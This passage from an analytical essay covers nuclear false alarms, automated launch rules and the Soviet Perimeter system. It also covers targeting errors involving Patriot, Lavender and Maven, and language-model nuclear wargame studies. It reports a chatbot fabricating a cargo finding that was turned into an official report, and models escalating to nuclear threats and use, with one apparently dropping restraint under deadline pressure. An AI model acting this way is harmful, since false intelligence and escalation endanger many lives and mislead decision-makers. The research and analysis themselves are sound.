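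Accounts differ on how close these alarms came to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". The Soviet news agency Tass, quoted in The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, claimed that the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes. Tass overstated the danger, since only the president could order a launch and no alarm had reached the conference that would include him.

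Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recounted a false alarm that Brzezinski had described to him. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June fault struck at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits Brzezinski being woken, and it produced numbers made of 2s and zeros, which fits 2,200 but not 250. If the story is accurate, a false alarm nearly reached the president, though he would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

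### Would a machine have launched in Petrov's place?

Stanislav Petrov dismissed the satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 because it showed just five missiles and because he knew that the system was new and little tested. Messmer explains that the system had misread sunlight passing through clouds, and that the authorities reprimanded Petrov for not following protocol.

Soviet leaders were unusually likely to believe such a report in 1983. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader by then, had been head of the KGB in 1981, when he made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would attack under cover of a NATO exercise.

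Most of the details of that night come from Petrov, who spoke publicly only years later. In 1987, Borning still had not been able to find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed.

Petrov's judgement removed a real danger, but nobody can establish that he "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation", as Messmer writes. His job was to assess the satellite alarm and report to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and the political leadership would still have had to decide what to do, and ground radars would soon have shown no missiles. However, frightened leaders with only a few minutes might have acted before the radar results came in.

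Bläsius and Siekmann suggest that an AI system would have started a counterattack, but it could have done so only if engineers had given it more authority than Petrov had. Even then, whether it launched would have depended on its launch rule. The table applies four possible rules to the main alarms.

| Launch if | 1960 | Nov. 1979 | June 1980 | 1983 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning of an attack arrives | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
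| A display shows at least 100 missiles | Uncertain | Launch | Launch | Hold | Hold |
| Satellites and radars both detect an attack | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Sensors detect a nuclear explosion | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

A machine with the first rule would have started a war in 1983. The second rule is based on one of Petrov's reasons. It would have correctly rejected the alarm that night, but not those of November 1979 and June 1980, which showed large attacks. An officer who relied only on that reason would have made the same mistakes.

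The last two rules pass every test, but only if the machine reads the sensors directly. In November 1979 NORAD's screen falsely showed launches that satellites should have detected and missiles that radars should have detected. A program that relied on that screen might have counted this as confirmation from both satellites and radars. In June 1980 the Pentagon's screen falsely showed that missiles had already landed, which could have misled a program waiting for signs of impact.

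Choosing a rule that works is easy in hindsight. Checking one kind of sensor against another is less open to this objection, because American designers had adopted the principle before the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Unlike a filter for moon echoes, it also works against unforeseen faults. It is harder to tell how a neural network would have reacted. Such a network learns its own patterns from data, so its response to unusual sunlight would depend on its training, and as Messmer notes, people find it hard to understand how it reaches a decision.

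### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation, left far fewer decisions to people. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on the political leadership and its communications would leave nobody able to order a reply. Once someone has switched the system on, it automatically passes launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. The crew then decides whether to launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos, according to the National Security Archive's 2012 account.

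The crew's decision would be a weak check. Petrov could talk to his superiors and wait for other sensors, but the bunker crew would have lost contact with the leadership and would probably have little information beyond the system's own reports. An officer who refused to launch would have to believe that the reported explosions had not happened or were accidental, and that communications had failed for some other reason. Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system put launch orders in so few hands, "with so much automation".

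None of the main false alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions. The closest case was in June 1980, when a faulty chip caused a false report that missiles had already landed. A fault in the equipment that combined Perimeter's explosion reports could in principle cause a similar false report, but communications would also have to fail for Perimeter's conditions to be met.

The evidence about Perimeter is thin. The Archive's account relies on *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman, and says that only Russian declassification can show how the system developed. It says only that the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s.

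### What 65 years without an accidental launch can show

The clean record of about 65 years rules out only a constant risk above roughly 5 percent a year and does little to distinguish between lower risks. The chance of getting through 65 years would be 52 percent at a risk of 1 percent a year and 94 percent at 0.1 percent, so the record favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

Survival also biases the evidence, as it did in the Brookhaven collider report, because nobody could record an accidental war that killed everyone. The bias is partial, since many accidental launches would leave survivors. Suppose half of accidental nuclear wars left nobody to study them. Among the histories that someone could study, a clean record would then favour a risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by about 1.4 to one, instead of 1.8. This correction further weakens an already weak inference, though philosophers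 disagree about how to reason from one's own survival.

Near misses are less affected, because people survive to report them. The cases here include eight alarms serious enough to count: October 1960, October and November 1979, March 1980 (set off by real Soviet missiles), 3 and 6 June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. None led to a launch. If each had the same independent chance of causing one, this record would rule out only a chance above about 31 percent per alarm, at 95 percent confidence.

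There were certainly other alarms. The National Security Archive's 2012 account mentions false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis that remained almost unknown for many years, and the false alert of 28 May 1980 did not become public until the 2012 release. Counting more alarms that ended safely would lower the estimated danger per alarm but not per year, because the alarms would also be more frequent.

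Conditions have also changed too much for the 65 years to be treated as 65 trials of the same experiment. In 1960 a warning was mainly used to get bombers into the air. Blair argued that safeguards weakened after planners included a "launch under attack" option in the late 1970s, because the United States no longer had to confirm an attack in the same way before retaliating. New systems bring new faults. Wright expected China to discover its own bugs as it built a warning system, as the Americans and Soviets had.

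The record is shortest for acute nuclear crises, the conditions that matter most. If those crises totaled two years, the absence of an accidental launch during them would be compatible with a risk as high as 78 percent per year of crisis.

### Safeguards or luck

Officials at the time credited the safeguards. Brown told Carter that the system had worked as designed in November 1979, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 "the human part correctly evaluated" the erroneous information. The November alarm is the strongest evidence for their view. The false attack was large and convincing, but officers found the contradiction within a minute, without unusual courage or insight, because they could compare NORAD's screen with data from the sensors.

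Luck seems to have mattered more in 1983. The alarm came in a tense year, from a new satellite system, and a great deal depended on the judgement of one officer, Petrov. One of his main reasons for doubting the alarm was that it showed so few missiles. He would not have had that reason if the reflection had looked like several hundred.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks luck also played a part in how the American alarms ended. They might have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or relations had been more hostile. The first scenario was plausible. Test data entered NORAD's system as real on 6 March 1980, and nine days later the sensors detected actual Soviet missiles from the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) notes in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths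 included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the two events had coincided, officers could not have dismissed the false data on the grounds that the sensors showed nothing.

Several false alarms can coincide during a crisis. Borning describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received reports that unidentified jets were over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down, and a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on an exercise.

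Sagan also criticises officials for blaming a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape instead of the organisation that let such a small fault spread. The failed corrections of March and June 1980 support his criticism. But because these errors were survivable, people learned from them. The Air Force fixed the test message and built the separate test facility, and no interceptors took off in June, although they had in November.

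The safeguards explain better than luck why the American computer alarms did not lead to a launch, but those alarms all came when no attack seemed imminent. There is too little evidence to credit either the safeguards or luck when a false alarm comes during a severe crisis. The alarms also do not show that only human judgement could have prevented a launch. The most important clue in 1979 and 1980 was that the sensors showed no sign of an attack, and a program could have checked that too. However, a program connected only to NORAD's messages would have received a false report of attack four times in seven months.

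## Errors of weapons and targeting systems in use

No nuclear false alarm has led to a launch, so there are no fatal mistakes by warning systems to study. Air defence batteries and targeting software have made many more decisions in war, and some of those decisions killed the wrong people. These cases show what happens to error rates outside tests.

### Failure rate and damage before correction

The harm a weapon does by mistake depends on how often it fails and on how much damage it does before a person can stop it. The defence analyst Scharre (2016) calls the second factor "damage potential" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Damage potential grows with how dangerous the task is, the weapon's speed and reach, the ammunition it carries, and the delay before anyone can intervene.

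The delay before a person can stop a weapon depends on the human role. Some weapons stop after each attack and wait for approval. Others keep attacking unless a supervisor halts them, and a fully autonomous weapon keeps attacking because nobody can intervene.

Suppose a faulty weapon carries 20 missiles and fires one a minute at the wrong targets. If a person has to approve each shot and notices the fault after the first, there is one wrong attack. If a supervisor needs five minutes to understand the problem, there are five, and if nobody can stop the weapon, there are 20. A fully autonomous version that failed on one mission in 1,000 would therefore average 0.02 wrong attacks per mission. A version with human approval that failed on one mission in 100 would average 0.01, half as many despite failing ten times as often.

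Identical weapons also have the same flaws. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had not found the fault, although the date line's location was well known. If 50 copies of the autonomous weapon encountered the same trigger at once, a single flaw could cause 1,000 wrong attacks.

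Supervising a very fast system may not reduce the damage. Scharre compares it to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in dense motorway traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control".

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them partly by how they fly. It can fire automatically or wait for the crew to approve an attack.

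On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

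The board found several causes. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The board also thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

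Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. This time the human role was weaker. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to make their launchers ready. Nobody meant it as an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

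In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles. Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But the Iraqi air force did not fly, and both planes that Patriots shot down were friendly.

The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The batteries therefore had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen. People with different interests could truthfully quote very different error rates for the two losses. If there were two million opportunities, the rate was one in a million. The rate per mission was about one in 20,000. The two aircraft were also two of the 11 targets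 the Patriots shot at, including the nine missiles, which gives a rate of 18 percent.

Scharre's analysis helps explain why the number of deaths stayed low. Each wrong engagement destroyed one aircraft, and a crew could then see the mistake and hold its fire. Correction across all the batteries took much longer. Dozens of them ran similar software, commanders still needed them to stop Iraqi missiles, and the second aircraft was lost ten days after the first. If every battery had been allowed to fire automatically at anything that fitted the broad rule for anti-radiation missiles, the same flaw could have destroyed many more aircraft before anyone disabled it.

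The task force also criticised how people used the system. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

### The Ukrainian airliner in 2020

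On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its forces were expecting retaliation. Bläsius and Siekmann suggest that a machine might have avoided the mistake.

In this case, a mobile missile launcher tracked the aircraft with its own radar, but a person decided what the aircraft was and whether to fire. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching the city. The operator took it for a hostile target, could not get a message through to his command centre, and fired without the permission he needed. An Iranian general said that the operator had ten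 seconds to decide.

A Canadian government team that examined the evidence in 2021 found no sign that the attack was planned. It placed much of the blame on senior Iranian officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners while their air defences were on high alert.

Whether a machine would have done better depends on its data. A program that received only the misaligned radar track would have made the same mistake about direction. With more data, it could have taken into account that the airliner was climbing, which a cruise missile attacking a city would be unlikely to do, and that its transponder was broadcasting its identity. It could also have detected that several other airliners that had taken off that morning also seemed to be flying the wrong way.

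A much simpler device, an electronic lock that opened only with a code from the command centre, would also have prevented the attack. The rules already required permission to fire, but when the message failed, nothing physically stopped the operator from firing without it. With such a lock, however, a crew cut off from its commanders could not shoot at a real missile either.

### Lavender and the 10 percent error

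Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants during the war that began in October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham published their account in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The officers said it analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

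By this account, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 percent were correct, and authorised wide use of the list. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. Those wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a name with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

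If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the marked people were not militants. With a sample of 300 names, the estimate would range from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. Yet if Lavender screened the entire population, 3,700 mistakes would mean that it wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600 and classified more than 99.8 percent of civilians correctly.

The sample could not show how many errors occurred later. The officers said that commanders sometimes demanded more targets, and that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. A lower threshold would probably have raised the share of errors above the sample's 10 percent.

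The 10 percent error rate also left out most of the civilian deaths the system could lead to. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, so an attack on a correctly identified target could kill many bystanders without counting as an error.

The Israeli army disputed the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement is about what to call the software, but the part about the check is more important, because an independent examination can hardly take 20 seconds. The officers spoke anonymously and nobody outside the army can inspect its logs, so the true error rate and the number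 of people killed through misidentification remain unknown.

If the officers are right, a person approved every attack, but Lavender's output still determined most of the decisions. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. The officers using Lavender mostly faced no such threat, so the 20 seconds they spent on each target reflected how many targets the army wanted.

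### The school in Minab and the Maven system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and some other counts exceed 170. Most of the dead were children.

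The best-established cause is an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from images that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the preliminary military inquiry found US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had used target coordinates based on old data. According to officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database (Bloomberg, summarised in Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

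AI's role is less certain. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, merges satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture. It can suggest targets, rank them, and propose which unit and weapon to use. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

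In March, officials and former officers blamed people for the Minab school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list compiled over decades, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. By September, Bloomberg's sources described a longer chain of failures that included rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

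These accounts can be reconciled. People could have left a false record in the database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and reviewers could have approved the recommendation because they were looking at the same record. However, Klare's article does conflict with Albergotti's sources. It says that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, while they describe a list that people had built long before the war. The Pentagon could resolve this by publishing its investigation, but it had not done so by late October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly partisan article, cites Bloomberg as reporting that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months.

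*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. A test that gave Maven a database entry for a military base and checked whether it proposed an attack would have marked the proposal as correct. For the people in the school, the relevant error rate was that of the whole process, including errors from old data.

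Nobody outside the military knows the error rate. If one school were the only error among 13,000 targets, the rate would be below 0.01 percent, but news organisations reported damage to other civilian buildings. If one record in 1,000 was as badly out of date as the one for Minab, 13 such attacks would have occurred. Faster targeting leads forces to act on more old records before anyone learns from the first mistake, although it does not make each record more likely to be wrong.

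AI might also have prevented the attack. Albergotti argues that software could have compared old and new satellite images and noticed the added walls and separate entrance, or found the school in online business listings. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence. This could help a great deal if the checking software uses fresh images and outside sources, but it will confirm the same mistakes if it consults the same database.

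### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN in September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out how it happened:

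1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which sent up aircraft and prepared an armed boarding party.
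5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation.

The third step probably did as much damage as the second. An officer might have doubted the claim in a chatbot's answer, but in a familiar official format it looked like the work of trained analysts, with no sign of how weak its basis was. Schuler adds that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

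All the details come from four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command had no immediate comment for the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

That judgement may be too strong. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and inspectors in a Saudi port found no such chemicals on board. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, but it would still have taken several more decisions to lead to war with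 China.

### Evidence that machines can be more accurate

Defenders of automation argue that fear, anger and fatigue cause many wrongful killings, and that machines have none of these. The roboticist Ronald Arkin adds that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing, while a soldier in the same position may have to shoot first.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats and believed that a fighter was diving towards them. Navy investigators later recovered data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly shown the aircraft climbing within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The investigators thought that stress had led crew members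 to distort what they saw to match the attack they expected. A program that only compared the altitude readings would have shown that the aircraft was not diving.

The 2020 airliner and Minab cases give weaker support to defenders of automated decisions. In both cases, available information contradicted the mistake, and a machine could have checked that information more thoroughly than people did. But this claim is made in hindsight, about machines that nobody had installed.

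Other evidence comes from civilian life. Scharre notes that autopilots have made flying safer, and Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Driving is a much easier test, because similar situations occur millions of times, companies can count the crashes, and nobody is trying to deceive the car. In war, an enemy deliberately creates situations that are new to the software. Scharre thinks machines may outperform people under normal conditions but fail badly outside them, making mistakes that no person would make.

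A fair comparison would measure how often machines and soldiers wrongly attack people under the same conditions. No army is known to have published one. Even if machines made fewer errors per attack, total deaths could rise. A system that makes half as many errors per attack but allows three times as many attacks will cause 50 percent more wrongful attacks. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies mostly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Using the same software to reject doubtful targets would test the defenders' argument much better.

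### How far these cases bear on nuclear weapons

Some of these errors could plausibly occur in nuclear warning systems too. A rule may be too broad, a sensor misaligned, a database out of date, or a report more confident than its source justifies. The cases also show that giving people more time to check does not always help.

| Case | What the machine did | What people did | Time for the last check |
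|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a jet as a missile | Approved the attack | About a minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a ballistic missile and fired | Made the launchers ready | None after that |
| Airliner, 2020 | Tracked an aircraft, with its direction wrong | Judged it hostile and fired | About 10 seconds |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Marked people as militants | Approved attacks | About 20 seconds, reportedly |
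| Minab, 2026 | Reportedly recommended the site | Kept the old record and approved the attack | A day or two |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified the cargo and formatted the report | Circulated the report, then checked it | Long enough to cancel |

The reviewers had far more time before the Minab attack than the Patriot crew, but they apparently relied on the same outdated record as the targeting system. The check on the Chinese ship worked because officials went back to the original intelligence. Officers dismissed the American nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 similarly, by looking directly at what the sensors had detected.

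We cannot estimate from these cases how often a nuclear system would make a fatal error. Patriots had millions of chances to misjudge an aircraft, while serious nuclear alarms number in the dozens at most. A nuclear launch also requires a president's order, which a junior officer operating a missile launcher cannot give. The public hears about weapons mainly when they kill the wrong people, so a list of known disasters is little help in estimating how many decisions were correct.

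Scharre's analysis shows why comparing error rates alone is misleading. An army can tolerate a higher failure rate in a weapon if people can stop it after the first mistake, as they could with the Patriots. In a large nuclear launch, the first mistake does most of the damage, so safety has to come from preventing that mistake or blocking the launch.

The Chinese ship is the most relevant case because it shows how AI could contribute to a nuclear crisis without being connected to nuclear weapons. If Americans had boarded the ship and people had died, both countries might have raised their military readiness. Officials who then received a missile alarm would already have thought an attack more likely, so, as in the earlier Bayes example, they would have judged the same alarm much more likely to be real. The officers assessing the alarm might never have known that a chatbot's mistake about the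 ship's cargo had led to that higher estimate.

No one knows how likely such a sequence is, and the Yinhe affair suggests that governments can get past a serious false accusation. Because a cargo ship moves slowly, the officials in 2026 could also still call back the aircraft and the boarding party when they found the error. A president facing a missile alarm would not have that advantage.

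## Experiments with language models and with people who rely on machines

A chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such systems give dangerous advice. Researchers have tried to measure this by testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in simulated nuclear crises. Others have studied the people who would receive the advice, because human review protects against a machine's mistakes only if the reviewers are willing and able to reject its advice.

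### Language models in charge of nuclear powers

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries in a wargame. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarise the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

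*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

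The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels. Each model played 14 games, counting both sides when it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but that figure may be too high. He counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher actions are only threats. A model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a tactical weapon.

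Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 45 of about 650 choices.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won six games out of eight when there was. Payne suspects that the model learned restraint from training in which people rate its answers, and that it abandons this restraint when defeat is close and certain. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

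The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive. Another described the end of the model's government and included the words "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

In the scenario most like a missile warning, the models received intelligence that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Claude's first response was that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and that acting on it could start the war it was meant to prevent. Claude pulled its forces back and eventually won. Its answer resembles Petrov's reasoning in 1983, so a program can at least produce the kind of doubt that people often treat as uniquely human. But this was one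 game, and in another game with the same scenario, Gemini ordered an all-out attack on the fourth turn, after its opponent, GPT-5.2, had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row.

### Accidents near the top of the ladder

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of games.

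All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

A model that stops just short of all-out war can therefore still cause it. Suppose each turn has a 10 percent chance of an accident, which is equally likely to escalate the conflict by one, two or three steps. A threat against cities is two steps below all-out war, so each turn at that level has a 6.7 percent chance of reaching it, and ten such turns have about a 50 percent chance. Claude never chose all-out war and no accident pushed it there, but it made threats of this kind in most of its games.

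Payne invented these accident rates, so they don't show how often real accidents happen. But the calculation does illustrate that the harm an error does depends on how far the conflict has already escalated, which an error rate doesn't measure. An accident that escalates the conflict by one step from nuclear signalling only moves tactical weapons forward, but the same step after a final nuclear warning destroys cities. A model that keeps escalating therefore makes every other fault in the system more dangerous, even if it never decides to launch.

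### Asking the same question five times

Payne's 21 games are too few to measure small differences between models. Jensen and colleagues gave up the long games to collect many more answers. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by putting different countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

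In the escalation scenarios, an answer could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these recommended a threat. Fewer than 2 percent of any model's answers recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude's did.

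The answers often changed from run to run. The next table shows how often the five answers to the same escalation question agreed, and how often a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Some nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
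| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this variation arises because language models generate text partly at random. Operators can reduce this randomness, which would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

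The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, the largest being an increase of about eight percentage points for DeepSeek.

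Good behaviour in one area did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. An official who chose a model for its restraint in one kind of test could be surprised by its advice on a different nuclear question.

### What would count as an error?

None of these percentages is an error rate, because Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct. A missile warning proves true or false within about half an hour, but a recommendation to threaten nuclear force can't be checked that way. The threat might prevent a war or start one, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

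The models could be compared with experts, but Jensen and colleagues point out that experts can disagree sharply. National doctrine is no better as a standard. Pakistan's strategy includes the threat of early nuclear use, so a model that recommends such a threat may be describing Pakistani policy accurately. When models advised China, a quarter of their answers mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model that correctly follows a dangerous doctrine would score well by that standard but could still recommend a catastrophic action.

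Disagreement between a model's repeated answers sets a minimum error rate, assuming that for each question a nuclear option is either right or wrong. If a model's five answers to a question include both nuclear and non-nuclear options, at least one must be wrong. This happened on 24 percent of questions, so at least 4.8 percent of all answers were wrong about whether to choose a nuclear option. The minimum is 2.6 percent for Gemini and 8.4 percent for DeepSeek. The true rates could be far higher, because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times adds nothing to this minimum. They could also be lower if both answers are sometimes defensible.

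Even the lowest of these figures would be far too high for a machine with authority to launch. They are less alarming for a tool that suggests ideas to a planner who has hours to think, but a planner who asks only once will not know that a second run might have produced the opposite advice.

Predictions are easier to check than recommendations, because the opponent's next move in Payne's games shows whether a forecast was right. Claude was the most accurate forecaster and badly underestimated the opponent's next action in only 6 percent of cases, but some of those cases decided the game. In one, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A forecaster that is usually right can still miss the most important moves, because an opponent's past behaviour is a poor guide when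 its situation changes.

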